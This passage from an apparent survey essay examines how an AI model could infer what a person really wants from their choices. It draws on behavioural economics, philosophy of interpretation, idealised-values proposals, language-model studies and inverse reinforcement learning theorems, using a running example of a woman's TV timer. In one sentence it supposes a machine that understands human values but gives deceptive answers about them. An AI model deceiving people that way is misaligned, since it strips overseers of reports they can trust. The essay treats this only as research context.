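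Kőszegi and Rabin reply that economists often face competing theories, and can look for situations in which the theories make different predictions. Their *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* describes evidence of this kind from a 2002 experiment, in which Giordano and colleagues offered long-term heroin users real doses of a heroin substitute at a fixed future time. Users who had recently had a dose would pay significantly less than users who were currently deprived, even though both groups were choosing for the same future situation. People without a craving seem to underestimate what a craving will be like, and Ana at breakfast may similarly underestimate how much she will want the next episode. Even if she does, this doesn't settle whether the assistant should satisfy that want, because someone can predict a craving badly and still be right to resist it.

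Kőszegi and Rabin think their method is no worse than ordinary economics for relying on assumptions, because even perfectly rational people's choices can't show what makes them better off without some assumption that no choice could test. In their most extreme example, a person who always chooses cake over a painful death might be happiest if someone imposed the death without offering a choice. No experiment on the person's choices could refute this, because every experiment would offer a choice. Common sense rules it out, but other cases are less clear. A person who gives money whenever asked may enjoy giving, or may give only to avoid guilt and wish that nobody had asked.

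Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) found evidence of this problem in a laboratory experiment on sharing money and in surveys about important economic decisions. People's preferences depended on which other options they had, so methods based on choice alone mismeasured how well off they were. Ratings of happiness and satisfaction didn't fully measure how well off they were either. An assistant that offers Ana another episode may therefore change how pleasant it is to go to bed, and her answer wouldn't reveal that change.

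### Is there a rational person inside?

Infante and colleagues object to the assumption that removing people's mistakes will uncover their true preferences. They call this approach *preference purification* and argue that it treats a person as an *inner rational agent*, with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a shell of human psychology.

They illustrate the problem with this view using a man called Joe, who picks cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows everything about how the cake would taste and how it would affect his health. But these facts may not determine how much pleasure is worth how much health. If they don't, SuperReasoner can take whichever food is displayed more prominently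 without any error in reasoning. Correcting Joe's mistakes may therefore not reveal a preference between cake and fruit, because he may not have one.

An experiment on coffee mugs presents a similar difficulty. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked some students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. The first group valued the mug at a median of $3.12 and the second at $7.12. Such a large difference is hard to justify, but it is also hard to say which figure is the mistake.

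Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. For example, many households fail to find the cheapest tariff when energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs. An analyst can check their choices against an objective ranking by price, but no such ranking exists for cake and fruit, or for television and sleep.

This is a strong argument against assuming that everyone has a complete set of hidden preferences. It is much weaker against correcting particular errors, since we can see that the tourist should have looked right without imagining a perfectly rational version of him. Bernheim and Rangel can also reply that they never assumed hidden preferences and are willing to leave some questions unanswered. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and identifies limits to his alternative.

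Sugden's alternative is to judge a situation by the opportunities it gives people, without asking which preferences lie behind their choices. People who know they are inconsistent may still want others to respect their choices. An assistant that followed this idea would let Ana use both the timer and the override. It would still have to decide whether the next episode starts automatically, and that setting could influence what she does. She has the same options either way, so the assistant can't choose between the settings by counting opportunities.

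*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds that the main approaches rely on different premises to get from observed preferences to the preferences that should count. Some assume that the preferences that count don't depend on context, while others hold that people are the final authority on their own good. These premises can conflict, as in the example of Ana's timer, where she exercises that authority differently in the morning and at night.

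Infante and colleagues suggest *regularisation* for those who want to keep the usual economic methods. This means making inconsistent data fit a consistent model without claiming to have discovered anything hidden. A doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient might do this with the patient's conflicting answers to an earlier survey. A designer could likewise treat Ana's figure of 1.39 as a convenient simplification. This is more honest than calling it her true preference, but it gives no reason to choose one simplification over another.

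### Interpreting people charitably

Philosophers have studied an even more basic version of the problem. Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his whole history and what he would do in other circumstances. From these facts, the interpreter must work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. The interpreter has more information than Ana's complete policy contains, because the physical facts include everything about Karl's brain.

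Donald Davidson argued that interpreters need a *principle of charity*, which is the assumption that the other person is mostly right about the world and reasonably consistent. If a stranger says the same sentence whenever it rains, a charitable interpreter guesses that it means "it is raining". Without charity, the sentence could mean "it is sunny" and the stranger could always be wrong about the weather.

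Lewis gives six constraints, two of which bear directly on wants. His version of charity requires the interpreter to attribute to Karl roughly the beliefs and desires we would have if we had lived his life. *Rationalisation* requires that Karl's beliefs and desires make sense of what he does. If he raises his arm, he should have beliefs and desires that make raising it a good idea. The other four constraints concern language. Karl should generally try to speak truthfully, his beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, and the meanings of his sentences should follow from a reasonably simple system. His attitudes should also be the same whether the interpreter expresses them in Karl's language or in ours.

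These constraints exclude the strangest explanations of Ana's behaviour, which neither more data nor a preference for simplicity could exclude. We would not want to be miserable if we had lived her life, so charity counts against the reading in which she wants the opposite of everything she seems to want. Rationalisation counts against the planner that ignores rewards, because that planner never acts for a reason.

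Lewis did not prove that his constraints select a single interpretation. He held that if they were shown to allow two perfect but substantially different solutions, some constraints must still be missing. This is closer to a statement of faith than an argument. Davidson accepted that several interpretations could be equally good, and compared them to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes such indeterminacy as the idea that no single way of determining a person's meanings and beliefs is uniquely correct. The comparison with temperature is reassuring only if the interpretations lead to the same actions. A forecast supports the same choice of coat in either scale, but two charitable readings of Ana's timer can support opposite decisions about the override.

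Much depends on who is interpreting. Someone who loves the series might think that Ana is too strict with herself in the mornings, while someone who values sleep might think that she gives in every night. Charity could also lead an interpreter to underestimate how unusual a person's wants are. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis wrote that he had stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way", because Karl is one of many beings of his kind. What a mental state usually does in people is evidence of what it is in Karl. An assistant could use what psychologists know about other people who stay up late, though this would help less if Ana were unlike them.

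### What people would want on reflection

Another approach is to ask what people would want if they were better informed and had thought more carefully. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a process called *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person revises their judgements about particular cases and their general principles until the two fit together. Armstrong and Mindermann mention it among several philosophical proposals for finding what people really want, and consider them all "underdefined and disputed".

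In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, which applies a similar idea to all of humanity. A very capable machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. Programmers would write only the starting procedure, and people's extrapolated wishes could later replace it.

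This proposal is appealing because the programmers don't have to list their own values or anyone else's. But their starting procedure still has to specify whose wishes count, which changes make someone a better judge, and how much agreement is enough. People's extrapolated wishes could correct a mistake in these choices only if the starting procedure were good enough to work out what those wishes are.

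Even requiring better information, which seems harmless, can have odd effects. A fully informed Ana would know how the series ends, so she would have less reason to watch the next episode. One solution is to ask what the informed Ana would want for the actual Ana, who doesn't know the ending. This avoids the problem, but the informed Ana might have changed in other ways that make her a poor judge of what the actual Ana enjoys.

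Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) raises a more general difficulty. Different ways of idealising the same person can lead to different values, and there may be no further fact about which has authority. Ana might spend a year reflecting among people who rise at dawn and conclude that television is a waste of her life. If she spent the year among novelists and film-makers instead, she might conclude that she had never taken stories seriously enough. Asking Ana after her year which kind of reflection to trust wouldn't settle the matter, because each version of her might recommend the kind she had done.

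Carlsmith still thinks reflection is useful, but argues that at some point people may have to decide what to value instead of expecting an idealised self to tell them. Ana can make that decision for herself, but it is harder for her assistant, which would be making it for someone else.

A defender of idealisation could reply that different kinds of reflection will lead to the same answers to many practical questions. Both versions of Ana would probably want her to sleep before an operation. Coherent extrapolated volition relies on such agreement, but it may offer little guidance on everyday choices.

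### Using people's judgements of mistakes

Armstrong's 2019 research agenda relies less on imagined people and more on real people's judgements. It begins with *partial preferences*, the limited comparisons people make in their minds. Ana might picture herself yawning through a meeting and feel that this would be worse than missing an episode. A machine would collect many such comparisons, partly from how she would answer brief hypothetical questions. It would also include her views about her own preferences, such as a wish to care less about television, then weigh everything and combine it into a single utility function.

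Armstrong aims for an adequate result and doesn't claim it would be the only correct one. This makes the agenda more practical than a search for Ana's one true set of values. But someone has to choose how to weigh a strong urge against a calm wish not to have it, and how Ana spends her evenings can't determine those weights.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that designers could also use people's judgements of one another's irrationality, which often agree. But they point out that these judgements vary with culture and even with the order of the questions. In 1984, Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and traced the differences to different cultural ideas of what a person is. Other researchers have found that people overlook some of their own biases, so Ana may not be the best judge of her mistakes.

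The *Allais paradox*, a puzzle about gambling, shows how difficult such disagreements can be to settle. Infante and colleagues give the following version.

| Situation | First gamble | Second gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| 2 | 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing |

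Many people prefer the first gamble in situation 1 and the second in situation 2. According to expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, this is inconsistent. Let winning nothing be worth 0, $500,000 be worth a, and $2,500,000 be worth b. Preferring the certain prize in situation 1 means that

a > 0.89a + 0.1b, so 0.11a > 0.1b

But preferring the second gamble in situation 2 means that 0.1b > 0.11a.

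Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, made these inconsistent choices himself. He then imagined each gamble as a lottery with 100 tickets and saw that, in each situation, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took, so only the other 11 mattered. Those 11 paid the same prizes in both situations. He decided he had made an error and switched to the first gamble in situation 2. Infante and colleagues point out that he could have removed the inconsistency by changing his other choice instead, and nothing in the theory showed which of the two was wrong.

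Other people don't always agree that there is an error to correct. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, some participants changed their minds about this puzzle after hearing an argument. A machine that learned about mistakes from them would have learned different things before and after the argument.

This evidence makes it unlikely that people's judgements could provide a complete theory of mistakes. Those judgements may still be useful, since the Allais paradox divides people unusually sharply, and hardly anyone would deny that the tourist who looks the wrong way is making a mistake. A designer could use only the judgements on which most people agree, but would then have to decide which people to ask and how much agreement to require.

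### Should the assistant allow the override?

| Basis for the rule | Answer for Ana's timer |
|---|---|
| Choices that agree | No answer, unless evidence shows that she misunderstands her options in the morning or at night |
| A theory of her mistake | No, if she lacks self-control at night. Yes, if she can't imagine in the morning how much she will want to watch |
| Opportunities | Yes, because she keeps both options |
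| Charity | Depends on what the interpreter would want if they had lived her life |
| Idealised wishes | Depends on what she learns and how she reflects |
| People's judgements | Probably no before an important meeting, but opinions would differ about an ordinary night |

All of these approaches start from people's own choices, wants or judgements, and none requires a list of what is good for everyone. Most also depend on a standard for when someone is in a good position to choose or judge. Bernheim and Rangel need to say when a person understands the options, and Kőszegi and Rabin need to assume that in some circumstances people don't make mistakes. Yudkowsky's programmers need to say what counts as thinking better. Two designers who set these standards differently could agree about everything Ana does and still disagree about the override.

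They would agree more easily if Ana's clock had stopped, and she started an episode at midnight thinking it was ten, then stopped watching as soon as she saw the right time. That choice would be a mistake by almost any plausible standard. A designer could start with cases like this one, in which the person would quickly accept the correction, but on most of her late nights Ana knows what time it is.

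## Can the rule itself be learned?

A designer could try to have a machine learn a theory of Ana's mistakes from data instead of choosing one in advance. Many human mistakes follow patterns, and machines are good at finding patterns. But Ana's behaviour depends on both her reward function and her planner. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that nobody can recover the two from behaviour alone, so a machine can learn how she errs only if its designer holds something else fixed.

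### What to hold fixed

A researcher could study Ana on a task where her goal is already known, such as a computer game played for money in which she can take a point today and lose some points tomorrow. If she takes the point whenever she would lose fewer than two points tomorrow, she gives tomorrow about half its proper weight. The researcher can then apply this weight to her television record, which fitted half weight and full weight equally well. With half weight, the record implies that she would be slightly better off in bed.

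This works only if Ana wants the money and treats tired mornings the way she treats lost points. A designer who doesn't know her goal in any task could instead assume that she is close to rational and let the machine learn how she departs from rationality. This assumption rules out the interpretation that she wants the opposite of everything she appears to want. It helps less with a large bias, which the machine could still mistake for something she wants.

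### An experiment with simulated people

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried both approaches on simulated people whose true rewards they knew. Each person moved around 14-by-14 grids with a reward or penalty on seven squares, and moves sometimes slipped sideways. One person planned perfectly. Two were hyperbolic discounters, one naive and one sophisticated. Another looked only a few steps ahead, and the last two overestimated or underestimated how reliably their moves would work. Six more planned in the same ways but chose with random noise. The rewards and walls changed from grid to grid, but each person's way of planning stayed the same.

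Shah and colleagues modelled the person's planner with a neural network that took a map and a set of rewards and returned a policy. They could make its policies match the person's either by adjusting the network while holding the rewards fixed, or by adjusting the rewards while holding the network fixed.

In the known-goals method, they trained the network on 7,000 grids with known rewards, then froze it and used it to infer the rewards on 1,000 others. The near-rational method used no known rewards. They first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together on 8,000 grids. For comparison, they inferred rewards with networks that imitated a perfect or a noisily rational planner and never adapted to the person.

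To score each method, they had a perfect planner pursue the inferred rewards and measured how much of the available true reward it collected.

| Planner used to infer the rewards | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect rationality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network trained on known goals | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
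| Network that starts near rationality and adapts | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact algorithm that assumes perfect rationality | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

On average, learning the person's biases worked better than either fixed assumption. But the networks planned imperfectly, and Shah and colleagues concluded that the resulting loss "dwarfed" the benefit of learning biases. For the person who planned perfectly, an exact planning algorithm recovered rewards worth 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% for the known-goals method and 86.2% for the near-rational one.

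The full results don't support so strong a conclusion. Learning from known goals gained about 10 points over assuming noisy rationality, and the loss for the perfect planner was 11 or 12 points. The exact algorithm also did very badly when its assumption was wrong. For the person whose only flaw was random noise, it recovered rewards worth 8.7% of the maximum, while the known-goals method reached 91.4%.

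The grids were also an easy test of learning biases, since the exact algorithm ignored every bias and still scored 95.8% for the people without noise. Shah and colleagues suspect that assuming perfect rationality works whenever a person eventually reaches the best square, because a planner that knows where that square is has nearly all the information it needs. Ana's evenings have no equivalent of that square, because she never settles on one option.

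Their results on prediction are more worrying. In one version, they left out the near-rational starting point and trained the network and the rewards together from scratch. This version predicted the perfect planner's moves on rearranged grids best, with 72.4% correct, but its inferred rewards were worth only 2.6% of the maximum. The exact algorithm, which recovered the best rewards, predicted only 25.7% of the moves. Moves are hard to predict because several are often equally good, but a designer who chose the most accurate predictor would still have ended up with almost worthless rewards.

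Shah and colleagues recommended a middle ground between learning everything from data and assuming a fixed list of biases. Some later work does this by learning one part of the planner and fixing the rest. Kim and colleagues' 2026 method, for example, learned how far ahead real pedestrians and drivers looked. Rawat and Rust mention a 2024 proof by Yao and colleagues that watching experts with different planning horizons can determine both their rewards and their discount factors. These are advances on Shah and colleagues' study, which used no human data. But a researcher has to suspect that people differ in foresight before building a method to measure it, whereas the original hope was to find biases that nobody had thought of.

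### Inferring beliefs from a known goal

Economists who infer preferences usually assume that people's beliefs match the facts, an assumption called *rational expectations*. If they already know what someone wants, they can drop this assumption and infer the person's beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust's example is professional tennis, where the server gets a payoff of 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it.

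*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) uses point-by-point records of whether professionals aim their serves to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. Given a player's goal, their choices show how often they seem to think each kind of serve works. The player's belief is mistaken if this differs from how often the serve actually works, which the outcomes show.

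The gaps made a large difference to how many games servers won. Anderson and colleagues calculated that Rafael Nadal won 71% of his service games against Novak Djokovic, and would have won 91.5% by aiming his serves in the best directions, as long as Djokovic didn't adapt. Small errors matter this much because a game consists of many points. Raising a server's share of points won from 50% to 55% raises his share of games won from 50% to 62.3%. The players' choices were nearly optimal given what they seemed to believe, so Anderson and colleagues mostly blame wrong beliefs about the two players' strengths and weaknesses, rather than an inability to choose well.

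Even when the goal is known, the same serves imply different beliefs depending on how far ahead the server plans. Anderson and colleagues compared servers who think about the whole game, the current point or only the current serve. Servers planning for the whole game would have had to be implausibly pessimistic about their chances, so in most cases the assumption that they planned for the current point fitted best. The researchers could recognise the pessimism as implausible because they had a record of how each kind of serve turned out, but nobody has a comparable record of how Ana's mornings would have gone if she had slept.

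The goal itself is also open to doubt. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, uses the same database to study how much risk players take when they serve. A riskier serve wins more points outright but misses more often. An earlier study by Klaassen and Magnus had found that players don't make this trade-off optimally. Dupuy assumes that they make it perfectly and asks what they must want. In this model, a player maximises

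P(win the point) + δ × P(win the point after a rally)

where δ measures how much extra the player values winning through a rally. Suppose a safe serve wins 60% of points, 40% of them being points won after a rally as a share of all points played, while a riskier serve wins 61%, with 30% after a rally. A player who cares only about winning should take the risk. With δ = 0.1, the two serves tie at 0.64, and with a larger δ, the safe serve is better.

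Dupuy estimates that δ is positive for 119 of 151 players, and statistically distinguishable from zero for 76 of those. Without this taste for rallies, players would win 2.4 percentage points more of their matches and could expect about $33,000 more in prize money at the 2025 US Open. Dupuy supports this by noting that top players spend about 90% of their training time on rallies, although servers win about 45% of their points with unreturned serves. This suggests that players enjoy rallies, but they may instead be wrong about which practice helps most.

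A coaching assistant that treated safe serving as a mistake would tell these players to hit harder, while one that used Dupuy's model wouldn't suggest a change. We can't use the known-goals method to decide between them, because it starts by assuming the goal. Few activities have as clear a goal as professional tennis, so the method would be harder to justify for most of what an assistant does.

### Learning at every level

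A designer who is unsure of these assumptions might want the machine to improve them over time. Yudkowsky gives two reasons to doubt that anyone knows how to do this. The only suggestion he knew of in 2017 was to give the machine a signal for "correct" and have it search for a program that fits the signal. That signal could fail for the same reasons as the button for reporting problems. Also, unless the learned rule is short and readable, good behaviour during development is little assurance of good behaviour later.

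Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, proposes a machine that learns without treating any source of guidance as final. According to Demski's *Learning Normativity*, people's behaviour contains a lot of information about norms, but nobody can learn norms from it alone. People's approval is also useful but can be mistaken, and rules are only likely to hold in typical cases.

Ana could guide such a machine at several levels. She could tell it not to start the next episode. She could tell it that last night's choice was a slip, which is guidance about what she wants. Or she could tell it to ignore anything she says after midnight, which is guidance about how to learn what she wants. Any of this guidance could be wrong, so the machine needs a way to judge it, then a way to judge that method, and so on without end.

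Ana can comment on only a few of these levels. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* explains that this is a problem for the lower levels too, because a machine that is very unsure how to learn can hardly learn anything. Demski's remedy is to share information between levels. If the machine finds that Ana's choices after midnight are unreliable, it can also give less weight to her midnight opinions about what counts as a slip, and to her midnight advice about whom to trust. It can then apply a pattern learned from concrete cases at levels nobody has discussed with it.

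A simpler design would add a separate component to supervise the rest. Demski rejects this because nothing would supervise that component. He wants people to be able to correct the entire chain of reasoning behind a decision, including the parts that judge other parts. They should also be able to object to a pattern of thinking without showing that it leads to bad results. The machine should generalise from these objections, because nobody can review every thought.

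This design raises puzzles about self-reference. If Ana tells the machine at one in the morning to ignore anything she says after midnight, that instruction also came after midnight, so following it gives the machine a reason to ignore it. In the discussion under the essay, Demski describes a similar circle, in which the machine's trust in a hypothesis can depend on its trust in that same hypothesis, and says it is "quite unclear" how such a machine should update its beliefs. *Recursive Quantilizers II* acknowledges problems in Demski's first formal model and revises it. It also questions the model's starting point, the *quantiliser*, a system that picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

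Sharing information makes the regress less damaging, because the machine no longer needs separate evidence for every level. But the designer still has to decide which patterns carry over. Ana may be unreliable at midnight about everything, or she may be unreliable about how tired she will be but unusually honest about what she enjoys. The machine would use her midnight remarks differently in each case, and it needs an initial estimate of which is more likely before it can learn from them.

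The initial view might only have to be good enough for people to correct it, which is a much weaker requirement than a complete theory of mistakes. The success of this approach would depend largely on how well people can judge methods. Many people accept a general principle until they see what it implies in a particular case, so their guidance could get worse where the machine relies on it most. *New year, new research agenda post* sets a related goal of modelling people in a way that respects their preferences about how they want to be modelled, and calls it highly ambitious.

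### Do language models already contain a human model?

Language models offer a shortcut because they have learned from an enormous amount of writing about what people want, do and regret. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett stresses that people can get this knowledge from GPT-4 by asking, whereas another machine might understand human values but not reveal them, or give deceptive answers about them. Barnett expected later models to provide a usable "human value function".

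In the discussion, Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people will approve of. He considers it much harder to make a machine's own preferences match those predictions. Barnett answered that he had never said Yudkowsky expected the prediction to be hard. He had claimed that researchers also expected it to be hard to write down an explicit function for human values, and that this now looks easier.

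A commenter summarised Barnett's position as the discovery of a very short program for human values, "call GPT and ask it what's good", and Barnett accepted this as reasonably accurate. Another commenter objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is equally short, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others found the comparison unfair, because a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a machine could consult a language model at every step and give it the full context. A language model is far more practical, but in both cases we would still have to ask whose view of the good the answer represents.

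There is also evidence that these systems have learned to model people as more rational than they are. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked five language models to predict how people choose between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. They had records of real people's choices in 9,831 such problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff, while people's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that strategy. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with people's real choices. When the researchers asked it to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers came closer to what people did.

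Liu and colleagues suggest that writers and editors remove many mistakes from text before a model learns from it. Such text might contain a lot of good reasoning about gambles and relatively few bad bets.

The language models also made inferences in the other direction. They saw which set of objects a person had chosen and inferred how much the person liked each object. Across 47 such choices, GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. Psychologists have found that people, too, expect others to be more rational than they are, so the models and the people shared this error.

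Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share normative assumptions to interpret one another's behaviour, and this result suggests that GPT-4o has picked up many of them from text. A designer who wants a machine to interpret Ana roughly as her friends would might therefore not need to list the assumptions explicitly. But her friends may look for a reason behind a late night that was only a slip, and a machine that interprets her as they do could repeat that mistake every evening.

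Models newer than GPT-4o also differ from people. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. In some versions the purchase was a treat, and in others a routine replacement. Every model chose the better product more often when the purchase was a treat, and the average model did so more than twice as often as when it was a routine replacement. People's choices shift in the same direction.

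According to the theory of human choice that Sun and colleagues used, this happens because people pay more attention to quality and less to price when they buy for pleasure. The researchers could measure both effects in ten of the models, using five kinds of context. The model's sensitivity to price and quality changed as the theory predicts for people in only 26% of the combinations of model and context. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably produce more human-like behaviour.

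These models sometimes made human-like choices for different reasons, which could matter if an assistant used one to stand in for Ana. The model might choose as she would at today's prices but differently after a price rise. However, Sun and colleagues tested how models choose for themselves, and a model could predict people well without choosing as they do. The same caution applies to the finding by Bini and colleagues (2026), in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, that more advanced models respond more like people in tasks about preferences but often respond rationally in tasks about beliefs. If such a model used its own answers to predict other people's, it could miss errors like Ben's when he picked up a can of anchovies because he thought it contained tuna.

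### Which predictions to act on

Christiano's complete table contained everything Ana would do and say, but it didn't show which parts to act on. Future models will probably predict people better, and training on records of real choices should help, but even a language model that predicted Ana perfectly would only make the information in that table easier to look up.

An assistant deciding whether to allow the override could ask such a model whether Ana will override the timer tonight, whether she will be glad at breakfast that she did, and whether most people who know her would advise her to go to bed. The model might correctly answer yes, no and yes. A designer who tells the assistant to follow the answer to one of these questions has chosen a normative assumption, even if the instruction is an ordinary English sentence.

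Asking a language model what would be good for Ana doesn't avoid this choice, because its answer will depend on how it weighs the many theories people have written about what counts as a mistake. The model can still make the designer's work much easier by applying many standards to the same case and showing where they agree. If Ana's clock has stopped, nearly all of them will favour telling her the time. On an ordinary night, the model could correctly predict that she will thank the assistant at the time for allowing the override and complain about it in the morning, but the designer would still have to decide how much each reaction should count.

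## How accurate must the human model be?

Every human model will be wrong somewhere, whether psychologists wrote it or a machine learned it from data, so a designer needs to know how much its errors distort the inferred values. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes two possibilities. If a mostly accurate model leads to mostly accurate values, a wrong model may be a manageable problem. If a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the values, the problem may be insurmountable in practice. Researchers have proved theorems that support each possibility, and these don't contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions.

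### Measuring the errors

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure error in the human model with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If Ana takes action a with probability P(a) and the model predicts Q(a), then

KL = Σ P(a) ln(P(a) / Q(a))

where the sum runs over her possible actions. The divergence is zero if the model predicts her probabilities exactly, and it grows as the predictions get worse. Hong and colleagues give the model the person's true reward function before comparing its predictions with what the person does, and they average the result over the states the person visits.

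Suppose watching is really better for Ana than going to bed by 0.9. Noisy rationality with β = 1 would predict that she watches on 71% of evenings. In fact she chooses a little more carefully than that, and watches on 80%. The divergence is

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.711) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.289) ≈ 0.021

An analyst who fits this model to her record will infer a gap of 1.39 instead of 0.9. Hong and colleagues measure error in the reward function by the squared distance between the inferred and true numbers, which here is 0.49², or about 0.24.

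### A tiny quirk in the wrong place

Their first theorem shows that a very small error in the human model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. It applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as deciding how hard to press a pedal. For any human model, any finite set of observations and any divergence above zero, there is a possible person who stays within that divergence of the model in every state, but for whom the analyst infers a reward function with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The observed actions are the ones this person is most likely to take, so the error doesn't come from an unlucky sample.

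For example, suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ describes what they want. Low numbers are better for them if θ is near 0, and high numbers are better if θ is near 1. An analyst sees them pick 1 and concludes that θ is near 1. But this person might also pick 1 when θ is near 0, because they then greatly overvalue a tiny interval around 1. The interval can be so narrow that this bias hardly affects their behaviour overall, but the only choice the analyst saw falls inside it.

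Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, and they are probably right. The proof works by inventing a person after the data are known, with a quirk exactly where the observations are. A real person's quirks don't depend on which of their actions an analyst records.

### When small errors stay small

The second theorem excludes such people by assuming *strong log-concavity*. Take any action and plot the logarithm of its probability against a number in the reward function. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, and a constant c measures the least amount of bending. Under this assumption,

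expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 2/0.5 × 0.02 = 0.08, which corresponds to an error of about 0.28 in the reward. Halving the divergence halves this limit, so better human models are worth working on.

The bound holds because the curve has a single, reasonably sharp peak at the reward the analyst infers, where the model fits the data best. If the true reward is a distance d away, the fit there must be worse by at least (c/2)d². But it falls short of a perfect fit by only the KL divergence, so (c/2)d² can't exceed the divergence, and rearranging gives the bound. The bound leaves out sampling error and the ordinary ambiguity of rewards, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data would determine the reward exactly if the human model were right.

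The bound depends heavily on c. For Ana's two options with β = 1, the bending equals P(watch) × P(bed), which is never more than 0.25. If the analyst knows that the gap lies between −1.5 and 1.5, c is about 0.15 and the bound is 0.28, just above the actual squared error of 0.24. If the gap could be as large as 5, Ana might watch on more than 99% of evenings, c would fall below 0.007, and the bound would be more than 6. When someone nearly always does the same thing, a slight error in the predicted probabilities can accompany a large error in the estimate of how much they care.

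Log-concavity seems natural in simple cases but can fail even on a grid of nine squares. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch if chocolate becomes more valuable to them. But in a nine-square example that Hong and colleagues found, moving up from the middle is the best action when a reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Someone who moves up could have a low value or a high one, and a slight change in the human model could switch the inference from one to the other. Hong and colleagues warn that a designer who relies on the bound in such a case could make a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

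Their experiments were more encouraging, because small divergences went with small reward errors in all of them. In three small grid worlds, simulated people headed for a distant goal past lava and a less valuable stopping place. Some underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and others cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, some simulated players misjudged their engines and others were still learning to play.

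Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then tried human models that mixed this policy with near-perfect play in different proportions. As the imitation policy's share rose, the inferred location of the landing pad became more accurate. This is good evidence that the theorem applies to real biases as well as invented ones, but the test was easy because only one number in the reward function was unknown and the researchers improved the model by adding the behaviour it was supposed to predict.

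### What the standard models tolerate

A designer may not need the exact reward function, as long as the inferred one leads to the right decisions. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data and ask which errors in the human model don't change those decisions at all. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one. Their stronger standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if a machine can't find or carry out the best policy.

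They apply these standards to three human models. In their version of noisy rationality, a person values each action as if they would act perfectly afterwards. In the maximum causal entropy model, the person gains something from being unpredictable at every step, so they may often take an action that isn't the best.

| Human model | When the best policies are right | When the whole ranking is right |
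|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Only if the person takes every optimal action and no others | Never guaranteed |
| Noisy rationality | If the person sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | If the only error is in β |
| Maximum causal entropy | If the behaviour is what the model predicts for some reward function with the same best policies | If the only error is in the weight on unpredictability |

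These conditions are both necessary and sufficient, within a framework that excludes behaviour that is impossible under the model. They give a precise reason to prefer noisy rationality to perfect rationality. If watching is better for Ana and she usually watches, an analyst who assumes noisy rationality will correctly infer that it's better, even if the formula for her mistakes is wrong. But if she gives tomorrow's tiredness half its proper weight, she may usually take the worse option. The condition then fails, and the analyst will recommend that worse option.

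### A wrong discount factor

None of these models can guarantee that the analyst will identify the best policies if the analyst has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about the effects of actions. Skalse and Abate show that the same is true of nearly any natural human model. They found the discounting result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily.

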